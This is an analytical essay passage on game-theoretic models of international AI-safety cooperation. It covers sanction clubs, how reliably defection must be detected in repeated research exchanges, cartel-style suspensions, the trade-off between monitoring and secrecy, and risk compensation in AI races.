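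Nordhaus tested this in a model with 15 regions. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining, mostly because it can charge the remaining outsiders the tariff.

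No region joined without a tariff, at any carbon price. With a tariff of 2% or more, the club reached full participation at prices of $12.50 and $25. At $50 it needed a tariff of about 5% to get more than 90% of the possible gain, and at $100 some regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10%. A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't raise the penalty for staying out. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because so many countries preferred to pay the tariff.

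If outsiders face a penalty *P*, the leakage condition changes so that joining is worthwhile when (1 − *L*)*v* + *P* ≥ *c*. With *v* = 4, *c* = 2 and *L* = 0.75, the club fails without a penalty but holds if *P* is at least 1. Nordhaus's results suggest that a modest penalty could support an exchange of inexpensive results, but not a club that required members to give up their most profitable systems.

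In AI, the obvious penalty is losing access to chips. Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from states outside the club. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of both hardware and software. O'Keefe wrote that the United States and its democratic allies held more than 90% of the chip supply chain by value. Some proposals for treaties against superintelligence include similar penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would aim export controls mainly at non-members, and *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with commentary, suggests that members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

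But withholding chips differs from a tariff in ways that weaken the comparison. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff benefits the country that charges it, so members are willing to apply it, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. Chips can also be smuggled. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law to track their location, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that export controls work only temporarily, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs.

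A further difficulty with China is that a penalty encourages a state to join only if joining removes it. The United States was already restricting chip sales to China for its own reasons when O'Keefe wrote, so threatening restrictions would add little. To create an incentive, the United States would have to offer to lift them. That would mean giving up part of its lead in exchange for shared safety research, because the chips would help China compete.

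*Some Simple Economics of AGI* favors using market access as the incentive. Democracies would exclude AI services without a safety certificate, so companies everywhere would have to prove their systems safe to reach the largest markets. This is closer to Nordhaus's tariff, though a border measure does little about a model whose weights anyone can download. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act already bars systems that break its rules, and suggests that if the United States and China adopted a similar agreement, other states would have a strong incentive to sign. That scenario starts with the two rivals already in the club, so it doesn't explain why they would join.

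Denying access to test facilities would be the mildest penalty. Members would lose almost nothing by refusing access, and excluded states could not get it by smuggling. A small state that cannot afford its own facility might join to use one, but China can build its own.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders do not retaliate and that there is only one club. China could answer a penalty with restrictions of its own, or start a rival club with easier terms. O'Keefe expects competition from Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions. Many countries joined the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade with non-members in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but this is not clear evidence that trade penalties work. Barrett cites an American government estimate that complying with the treaty would have brought the United States benefits of $1,373 billion, against costs of $21 billion, even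 if no other country had taken part.

### A club of allies

Penalties work least well on the main rival, so the United States could start with its allies. The network of AI safety institutes already connects mostly friendly governments. Allies are less likely to use shared research against one another, so members can exchange results that they would not send to China, including details of unfixed weaknesses and safety methods that would also make AI much more capable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also notes that clubs of like-minded countries reach decisions more easily.

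*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for developing advanced AI in a partnership between American companies, the United States and its allies. The partners would share costs and decisions, which would make it harder for one leader to act recklessly alone. The paper also suggests that rivals would find such a partnership less threatening than a purely American project, because they would have less reason to fear one government secretly ordering a surprise attack. However, China could equally see an alliance that pools its AI research as a larger threat than a single country.

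An allied club can make Chinese systems safer only if it shares its results outside the club. This limit matters more if the excluded state catches up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ruins both companies. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, a club without the leading state, or without a state about to take the lead, leaves out the state that determines everyone's risk.

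Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives the allies a reason to share with an outsider. Faster progress in safety makes it easier for both companies to hold back, because they can pause until safety catches up and the wait is shorter. Gan's laboratories, by contrast, responded to better safety research by racing harder. Sharing wouldn't guarantee restraint, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can develop. Both companies in the model have the same level of safety, which is more realistic if both sides have the safety methods than if one keeps them secret.

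An allied club could admit China later, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that starting with a closed group may make it harder to enlist other countries. By then the members would have written the rules, and China would have had reason to develop its own.

A club with two levels of membership might avoid some of this. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) extends Nordhaus's model so that an inner group sets its own carbon price and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In the model, the stable inner group is the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would if they acted separately. For AI, allies could keep test questions and sensitive methods in an inner group while exchanging incident reports and verification tools with China in an outer one. China would have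 a reason to take part if it could not get those reports and tools elsewhere.

The outer exchange would work differently from a large club. A club of ten can expel one member and carry on with nine, but if the allies act as one party and China as the other, neither can expel its partner without ending the exchange. Each side can still threaten to stop sharing if the other stops, but it can act on that threat only if it notices that the other has stopped.

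## Repeated-game models: how quickly and reliably defection must be noticed

The threat to stop sharing relies on a general result that game theorists call the folk theorem. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, the theorem shows that repetition can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and detect and punish departures well enough. A short calculation gives these thresholds for two states exchanging research.

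### How much detection sharing needs

Suppose A and B exchange research every round. Receiving the other's research is worth *v* and sharing costs *c*, as before, so each state gains *v* − *c* a round. If one of them withholds, its partner notices with probability *q* and never shares again. Otherwise, the exchange continues. Each state weights the next round by a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1. A state with a *δ* of 0.9 cares nine tenths as much about the next round as about this one, because it is impatient or because it thinks there may be no next round.

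By withholding once, A saves *c*. It still receives B's research in that round, so it loses nothing straight away, but it puts every later round at risk. The next round is worth *δ*(*v* − *c*) to A today, the one after that *δ*²(*v* − *c*), and so on, which adds up to *δ*(*v* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*). A loses this sum only if B notices. Withholding therefore doesn't pay as long as

*c* ≤ *q* × *δ*(*v* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*)

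which is the same as

*q* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*c* / [*δ*(*v* − *c*)]

If A doesn't gain by withholding once, it doesn't gain by withholding repeatedly, because after each unnoticed defection it faces the same choice again.

If *δ* = 0.9, *c* = 2 and *v* = 4, A saves 2 by withholding and risks losing future cooperation worth 18, so B needs to notice only one defection in nine (*q* = 0.11). If *v* is 2.4, future cooperation is worth 3.6 and the needed *q* rises to 0.56. If *v* is 2.2, future cooperation is worth 1.8, which is less than A saves, so even certain detection would not deter A.

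The requirement is mild when the research is worth twice what a state gives up by sharing it, but it rises steeply as that margin shrinks. Reducing *v* by 40%, from 4 to 2.4, makes the required *q* five times as high. Two states that can't monitor each other well would therefore do best to start with results that are valuable to the recipient and that the sender loses little by sharing.

The chance of detection also depends on what A and B exchange. If A doesn't turn up to a joint test, B knows at once, but B can easily miss that A has hidden an accident or shared only its second-best results.

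### Lags and false alarms

B may also find out late. Suppose that B always discovers the withholding, but that A gains for *k* rounds before B responds. In each of those rounds A gets *v* instead of *v* − *c*, and afterwards it gets nothing. Sharing for ever is worth (*v* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) and withholding is worth *v*(1 − *δ*^*k*)/(1 − *δ*), so sharing is better when

*δ*^*k* ≥ *c*/*v*

With *v* = 4, *c* = 2 and a lag of four rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.84. Splitting a yearly exchange into monthly ones helps only if B also finds out about a defection sooner. Otherwise the lag contains twelve times as many rounds, which cancels out the benefit of a *δ* closer to 1.

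Mistakes in the other direction do damage too. If A's laboratories have a poor year, B might think that A is holding something back. Let *φ* be the chance, in each round, that B takes an honest A for a defector and ends the exchange. Withholding now raises the danger of a collapse from *φ* to *q*, where before it raised it from zero. A also has less to lose, because it expects a mistake to end the exchange sooner or later. The condition becomes

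*q* ≥ *φ* + [1 − *δ*(1 − *φ*)]*c* / [*δ*(*v* − *c*)]

With *v* = 4, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required *q* from 0.11 to 0.21. It also lowers the value of the whole exchange from 20 to 13.8 for each state, even though neither state has cheated. If A makes the same mistakes about B, the required *q* is 0.27.

The table shows all three requirements for *δ* = 0.9 and *c* = 2. The last column assumes that B always finds out eventually and never raises a false alarm.

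| Value of the research received (*v*) | Needed *q* without false alarms | Needed *q* if B wrongly suspects A in 5% of rounds | Longest lag the exchange survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0.11 | 0.21 | 6 rounds |
| **3** | 0.22 | 0.37 | 3 rounds |
| **2.4** | 0.56 | 0.86 | 1 round |
| **2.2** | Impossible | Impossible | None |

If B becomes more suspicious, the exchange can fail even though B catches more defections. Suppose that *v* is 4 and that B catches 20% of defections without ever accusing A wrongly. The exchange is stable. If B now acts on weaker evidence, it might catch 25% of defections but also accuse an honest A in 10% of rounds. The needed *q* then rises to 0.31, and the exchange fails.

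### Fast progress and decisive leads

A state that expects the race to end soon has little reason to protect a long exchange. Suppose that each round lasts a year and that A would otherwise care about next year as much as this one, but sees a 30% chance that one side will have won by then. A's *δ* is then 0.7. With *v* = 4 and *c* = 2, B must notice a defection with a probability *q* of at least 0.43, about four times the minimum when *δ* is 0.9. If *δ* is 0.5, B must notice every defection, and if it is lower, even that can't sustain the exchange.

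Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both states know when the race will end. If both are sure that the tenth round is the last, neither has a reason to share in it, since there is no future cooperation to protect. Both then know that sharing in the ninth round won't get the other to share in the tenth, so they withhold in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about when the race will end helps cooperation, provided the end isn't likely to come soon.

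The prospect of a decisive lead also increases the temptation to withhold results. If holding back one round's results gave A a 5% chance of a lead worth 100, A would gain 7 by withholding instead of 2, and the required *q* would rise from 0.11 to 0.39. According to a commentary in the security magazine War on the Rocks, arms control has sometimes rested on both sides accepting that they are equal and vulnerable, and a race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level, and it weakens if the loser would still share in the benefits. A credible promise to share the gains from advanced AI could therefore make an exchange of safety research easier to sustain.

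Fast progress also leaves less time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following state that have both stopped making their AI more capable but could secretly start again. In the main example, each state gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if they race. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout because it lowers the average result of breaking out to 2.5, but a state that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

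The leader has to discover a breakout before the follower catches up, and this gets harder as the pause goes on because both states keep adding computing power. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth from month 18.9 onward. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

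If the two states also commit to the same safety effort and can verify it, the pause lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation is worth more and breaking out is less tempting. These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan assumed for illustration. A research exchange should tolerate slower detection of defection than a pause, since few safety results would decide a race if a state kept them secret for a few months.

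*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers much faster monitoring, with agreements that states could check almost in real time. It notes that a defector would then have to complete its decisive move extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. This monitoring applies to what computers are doing, so it doesn't help B learn about a result that A's researchers have written down but not sent.

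### Why honest partners may have to punish each other

Ending the exchange for good is the harshest response, and it is wasteful because a false alarm can trigger it. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied the same problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Like rival states, the members of a cartel have to police their own agreement.

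In the model, each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much, or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every firm can infer that a low price is due to weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because otherwise any firm could overproduce and blame the market, and the cartel would collapse. Each firm does best to compete while the others are competing, so none has a reason to abandon the punishment. Green and Porter add that the most profitable cartel doesn't restrict output as tightly as a monopolist would. Its members accept lower profits between price wars to make the wars rarer or shorter.

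Two honest governments might likewise have to suspend their exchange occasionally over evidence that probably has an innocent explanation. To outsiders, the agreement would seem to have broken down, even though it was working as intended. The governments might also do better to ask less of each other than they could, which would reduce the temptation to withhold research and let them overlook more suspicious evidence.

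The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the firms all see the same price and so know when a punishment begins and ends, whereas states watch each other partly through secret intelligence. If B stops sharing because of something only B has seen, A may mistake the suspension for a defection and respond with one of its own. It would be safer to tie suspensions to events both sides can observe, such as a missed joint test.

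### How long a suspension should last

Green and Porter contrast their cartel with an earlier model by James Friedman, in which firms that suspect cheating compete forever. Information in that model is perfect, so the firms never have to carry out this threat, but with false alarms they eventually would.

Suppose that after an alarm the two states stop sharing for *T* rounds and then start again. If *V* is what the exchange is worth to an honest state, then

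*V* = (*v* − *c*) / [1 − *δ*(1 − *φ*) − *φδ*^(*T*+1)]

and the needed detection probability is

*q* ≥ *φ* + *c* / [*δ*(1 − *δ*^*T*)*V*]

With *v* = 4, *c* = 2, *δ* = 0.9 and a 5% false-alarm rate, this gives:

| Length of the suspension | Needed *q* | Value of the exchange to each honest state |
|---|---|---|
| **1 round** | Impossible | – |
| **2 rounds** | 0.68 | 18.4 |
| **5 rounds** | 0.37 | 16.9 |
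| **10 rounds** | 0.27 | 15.5 |
| **Permanent** | 0.21 | 13.8 |

A one-round suspension never deters A from withholding, because withholding saves it 2 and the lost round is worth only 1.8. The best suspension is the shortest one that deters defection. If B catches 40% of defections, five rounds are enough, and each honest state keeps 16.9 instead of 13.8. If B catches only 25%, even ten rounds are too short, and the states have to accept a suspension closer to a permanent break.

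Graduated punishment would adjust the response to the evidence or the number of offences. B might answer a first unexplained gap with a request for an explanation, a second with a short suspension, and a third with a long one. This spares honest partners, but it also lets a dishonest one defect once without punishment.

A more general argument against frequent mild penalties comes from Pearce, who refined the cartel model with Abreu and Stacchetti in 1986. In a later passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), he explains that a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of signals, which is worse for distinguishing good behaviour from bad. If B acts only on strong evidence, it might catch 30% of defections and wrongly accuse A in 1% of rounds. A five-round suspension then deters A, and the exchange is worth 19.3 to each state. If B acts on weaker evidence,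 it might catch 60% of defections and wrongly accuse A in 10% of rounds. A four-round suspension is then enough, but the exchange is worth only 15.3 to each state because they spend much more time in suspension.

Severe penalties are also hard to believe, as with Barrett's treaties, because B would gain by resuming sharing. A suspension with a fixed end is more credible because B gives up much less. In these models, two states that need each other's safety results do better if they require strong evidence of defection before suspending sharing, make the suspension long enough to hurt, and then resume.

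### Racing, pacing and hidden capabilities

So far, a state caught defecting has lost only its partner's research. The threat is harsher in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where defection can bring a return to racing. The paper models two firms that risk a shared disaster if the leader gets ahead of safety research. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

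Racing means developing at full speed, while two level firms pace if they advance together exactly as fast as safety research. Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it actually is. Pacing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing is one when it is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, two values they use as an illustration, the regions are:

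| Speed of safety research | Only racing | Both possible | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***g* = 0.5** | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| ***g* = 0.9** | Hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

When the hazard is low, either firm can secure the profits of a race by racing, whatever its rival does, and those profits exceed what it would earn by pacing. When the hazard is high, a leader gains from pacing briefly even if its rival never slows down. At intermediate hazard levels, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that slows down alone gains only a brief period of safety and loses its lead. In one of the paper's examples, slowing down first is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately.

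The threat that supports pacing resembles the permanent end to sharing. Both firms pace until either stops, and then both race forever. Below the upper cutoff, this works if and only if firms are better off pacing forever than racing forever. The threat is credible because racing is an equilibrium, meaning that a firm does best to race when its rival is racing.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, but racing can still occur. If the risk starts at zero and grows slowly as the leader gets further ahead of safety research, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous by keeping that gap smaller. Very fast safety research can rule out racing if the risk instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as the leader gets ahead of it.

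Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their newest models for a fixed lag before releasing them. A firm that breaks the pacing arrangement can race unseen and has a lead by the time its rival responds. Pacing fails at low hazards whatever the lag, can survive any lag at high hazards, and in between can survive only if the lag is short enough. With the values above, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a fixed risk above the safety line, the longest lag pacing can survive under the paper's formula is about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator of AI models, such as METR, follow their internal work.

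More transparency doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm decides only when to stop developing for good, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, the firm that stops first stays exposed for so long that racing forever can be an equilibrium. In one example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

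The firms in that paper may also doubt whether their rival would ever stop. If a firm gives this a chance of about 8%, both firms can still agree to stop at the same moment when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. When the delay is shorter, each prefers to wait for news that the other has stopped, so they don't stop together. Stopping first is worthwhile for a firm only when the delay is below about 0.6 units. A research exchange could have the same problem if each state can quickly check what the other has sent and waits for the other to send first. Releasing results at the same moment would remove the advantage of going second.

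None of this shows directly that states would share safety research. The players are firms that care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who counted the wider harm of a disaster would find it easier to pace. A larger gap is that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* takes *g* as given, so no firm pays for safety research, withholds it or gives it to its rival. The paper therefore shows how the firms would respond if sharing sped up safety research, but not whether either would choose to share. Its finding about lags carries over more easily because it depends on how much a defector gains before anyone can respond.

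### When monitoring reveals too much

States often refuse better monitoring, even though it seems to solve most of these problems. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it isn't. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it also gives the monitoring state information that would help it in a war or an arms race. If that state learns too much, it may prefer to abandon the deal and use what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to satisfy one state without endangering the other.

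In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, however great the temptation to cheat. The monitoring would never have to be perfect. Secrecy about arms is therefore not enough to explain why states fail to limit them, since they could choose to open up. An appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

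A rough version of the trade-off can be added to the sharing condition. Let *v* = 3, *c* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9, and suppose that monitoring which catches a fraction *q* of defections also exposes secrets worth *q* to the monitored state in every round. Each round of exchange is then worth 1 − *q*, and sharing holds when 9*q*(1 − *q*) is at least 2, which requires *q* to be between one third and two thirds. With less monitoring, defections are caught too rarely to deter cheating, and with more, the exchange is no longer valuable enough to protect. If the exposed secrets were worth 1.25*q*, no level of monitoring would sustain sharing.

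Coe and Vaynman found the same tension in three very different periods, including the years after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Inspectors who learned enough to clear Iraq would also have learned how to reach its leader. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this false alarm contributed to the 2003 war.

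Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them, so states could check the limits without inspections. Checking armies and aircraft factories would have required inspections, and Britain feared that these would reveal its shortage of supplies, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

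Carefully chosen inspection terms can ease the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets, as they did in the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce limits on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections on their own soil either. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower ones. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing the design of the others. Some cheating could still have escaped notice, but both sides judged the risk of detection high enough to deter it.

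These cases come from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They show that the trade-off existed and worried officials, though other obstacles may also have mattered. The model also leaves out false alarms, which the Iraqi case suggests can be very harmful.

AI looks more like the aircraft factories than the battleships. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when a state keeps other secrets in the same place, and when civilian and military activity are hard to tell apart. A data centre that a rival wants to inspect for agreed safeguards may also hold model weights, commercial secrets and military projects. AI may also worsen the trade-off when states use it for surveillance. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that AI and small satellites can help states both check agreements and spy on each other, so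 better technology does not necessarily make agreements easier to reach.

Coe and Vaynman suggest, as one remedy, that a third party inspect both states and report only whether they are complying. Both states would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep whatever else it learned confidential. Verification tools that confirm a single fact would serve the same purpose without an inspector.

Monitoring a research exchange requires less intrusion than monitoring arms control in one respect, because B can learn something about whether A is sharing by examining what A sends, without entering A's facilities. This does not help B detect whether A is skipping the agreed safeguards or diverting shared work.

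## Models of information: when sharing helps the sharer, helps the rival or raises the risk

The calculations so far have treated the value of shared research to its receiver (*v*) and its cost to the sender (*c*) as fixed numbers, but both depend on how the receiver uses the research, what else it learns from it, and whether it believes the findings. With *v* = 4, *c* = 2 and a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, each state has to notice at least 11% of defections (*q* = 0.11) for sharing to last. This minimum can rise or fall a great deal with any of these details.

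### A state that gains from its rival's safety

Suppose that A's own people are safer when B's AI systems are safer, and let *e* be what A gains in this way each time it shares. Sharing then costs A only *c* − *e*, and the condition becomes

*q* ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*c* − *e*) / [*δ*(*v* − *c* + *e*)]

With *e* = 1, the needed *q* falls from 0.11 to 0.04, because A saves less by withholding and loses more if the exchange ends.

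If *e* is greater than *c*, A does best to share even if B never sends anything back, which leaves A with nothing to bargain with. For example, if *e* is 3 for A and 0 for B, and A shares every round regardless, B can keep its own research to itself and get 4 a round, while A gets 1. If both shared, A would get 5 and B would get 2. A could threaten to stop sharing, but B can ignore the threat because it knows A would lose 1 a round by stopping. Olson and Zeckhauser saw the same weakness in the ally that cares most about the common defence.

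A could still make a limited threat. Suppose both states expect a two-round suspension after any defection, and B will resume sharing only once A has carried it out. It is then worth A giving up 1 per round for two rounds to get B's research back afterwards. But both states would gain by skipping the suspension, so they would be tempted to agree to do so, and B would then have no reason to fear the next threat.

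A more practical answer is for A to trade something it would not give away. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. The leader has leverage only if it would otherwise have kept the discoveries to itself. A state in A's position would do well to publish the results for which *e* exceeds *c* and trade the others.

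### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Now suppose that A counts part of B's gain as its own loss. Let *r* be the weight it gives to B's gain, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). By withholding, A saves *c* and also keeps B from gaining *v*, which is worth *rv* to A. Each round of exchange is worth less, because A subtracts *r* times what B gains. The condition is now

*q* ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*c* + *rv*) / [*δ*(1 − *r*)(*v* − *c*)]

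Here *c* covers only staff time and exposed secrets, since *rv* already accounts for A's lost lead. The needed *q* doubles to 0.22 when *r* is 0.25 and doubles again to 0.44 when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is above about 0.73, even certain detection can't sustain sharing. At *r* = 1 the exchange is worth nothing to either state, because B's gain cancels out A's. A safety benefit to the sharer lowers the needed *q*. If *e* is 1 and *r* is 0.25, the two effects roughly cancel, and the needed *q* is 0.10.

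Political scientists argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s about how much states care about relative gains. Joseph Grieco, a realist, held that states have no higher authority to protect them and so fear that a partner that gains more will later use its advantage against them. They may therefore turn down deals that would benefit both sides. Duncan Snidal answered that this fear is a serious obstacle when only two states compete, but a much smaller one when there are more, because a state that refuses to deal with one rival can fall behind all the others that do. In AI, the United States and China come close to the two-state case, so Snidal's argument gives less reason to expect cooperation there than in trade.

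Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the dispute was not about what states want. The states in his model care only about their own gains. But if war would do little enough damage for force to be a real option, a state that falls behind may lose what it has, so states avoid deals that favour their rivals. When war would be too destructive, the same states cooperate. On this view, *r* depends on what a rival could do with its gain and isn't a fixed trait of a government.

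The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) recommends Powell's work and gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India. The agreement confirmed a line that China had largely imposed, so India got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. Safety results differ from land or a lead because both rivals can use them at the same time.

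It therefore makes sense to apply *r* only to the capability spillover, the part of *v* that makes B more capable. Suppose that A counts this part fully as its own loss and doesn't mind the rest. The needed *q* is then 0.17 if the spillover is a tenth of *v* and 0.33 if it is a quarter. If it is two fifths, B must notice every defection. Even states that count each other's capability gains fully as their own loss can exchange research if the spillover is small enough. Engineers can judge better than game theorists which research meets this condition.

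Spillover that helps a rival catch up can make both states safer or put both in more danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that decide when to deploy a technology they don't yet fully understand. If the states are highly hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it will cut corners on safety for a chance to win, and catching up lowers the shared risk. If they are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is weak, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so catching up raises the risk.

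### Better safety methods can invite more risk

Sharing safety research can disappoint the state that shares it even if the research has no spillover. One possible reason is risk compensation, in which people take less care when they are better protected. Economists have long argued about whether people in safer cars drive less carefully. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace the idea to Lave and Weber in 1970 and credit Peltzman with applying it rigorously in 1975, in a study of American car-safety rules. Engineers and policymakers disagreed about whether to take it seriously.

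Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe applied it to AI in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to build an interactive version of the model, explains how a safety breakthrough that every company and government learns about could leave AI systems just as risky as before. Developers in the model choose between safety and performance. A breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but developers can respond by choosing higher performance to beat their rivals, which can cancel the entire safety gain.

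In a simple model, a new safety method lowers the risk of disaster only if the developer can't offset the whole gain by building a more powerful system. Suppose each unit of performance adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and a developer accepts a 30% chance, so it stops at three units. The most powerful system anyone can build has four units. If a new method cuts the danger to 8 points a unit, the developer moves up to 3.75 units and the risk is still 30%. If a better method cuts it to 5 points, the developer would like six units but can build only four, so the risk falls to 20%.

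For such a developer, a safety method lowers the risk only if it is good enough to bring the developer to the limit of what it can build. A reckless developer is already at that limit. If it runs a four-unit system at a 40% risk, the weaker method lowers the risk to 32%, because the developer can't move to higher performance. Modeling Cooperation also concludes that safety improvements may help most when developers care little about safety. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety work when the competitors aren't already deploying the riskiest technologies.

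The benefit of sharing is therefore least certain when it brings small improvements to the systems of a fairly careful rival, but this does not mean that such improvements usually raise the risk. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement raises total risk in the model only under restrictive assumptions, which it considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, faster racing cancelled at most about a third of the safety gain. The example also assumes that developers accept a fixed amount of risk, but a real developer might keep some of the extra safety.

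Capability spillover makes risk compensation worse because it raises the limit on what the developer can build. If the better method also made a five-unit system possible, the developer would build it, and the risk would be 25% instead of 20%.

How B responds to the extra safety affects how much A should expect to gain from it. Suppose A would gain 1 a round if B kept its performance unchanged, but B uses half of the extra safety to take more risk. Then *e* is 0.5 and the needed *q* is 0.07 instead of 0.04. If B's response left A worse off by 1, the needed *q* would be 0.33. Before sharing a method, A would want to know whether B meant to use it to make its existing systems safer or to release more powerful ones. An agreement to share the method and limit what B deployed would keep *e* from falling, but A would then have to check B's systems as well as B's contributions.

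### What a rival learns about the race

B can also learn from shared research how far A has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

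The number *μ* measures how much skill can matter. At *μ* = 2, the largest possible gap in skill is twice what a team could gain by abandoning all precautions. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival's success and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Neither team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
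|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, *μ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 1, *μ* = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest, but states that run large AI programmes are unlikely to be so ignorant about themselves, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. A team that knows only its own skill takes big risks only if that skill is low, and such a team wins only if the other is even less skilled. When skill levels are public, the danger comes when the two teams are nearly level. As *μ* grows, two nearly level teams remain much more likely than two weak ones. Public knowledge is therefore usually riskier in the table, but it is safer at an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, where precautions matter a lot and the teams are less hostile.

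Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that states could lower it by sharing discoveries and merging projects. At *μ* = 2, halving the enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, while keeping their skill levels private instead cuts it only to 33%. An exchange that revealed each side's progress could therefore still make both safer if it also made them less hostile. The model doesn't show whether an exchange would have that effect.

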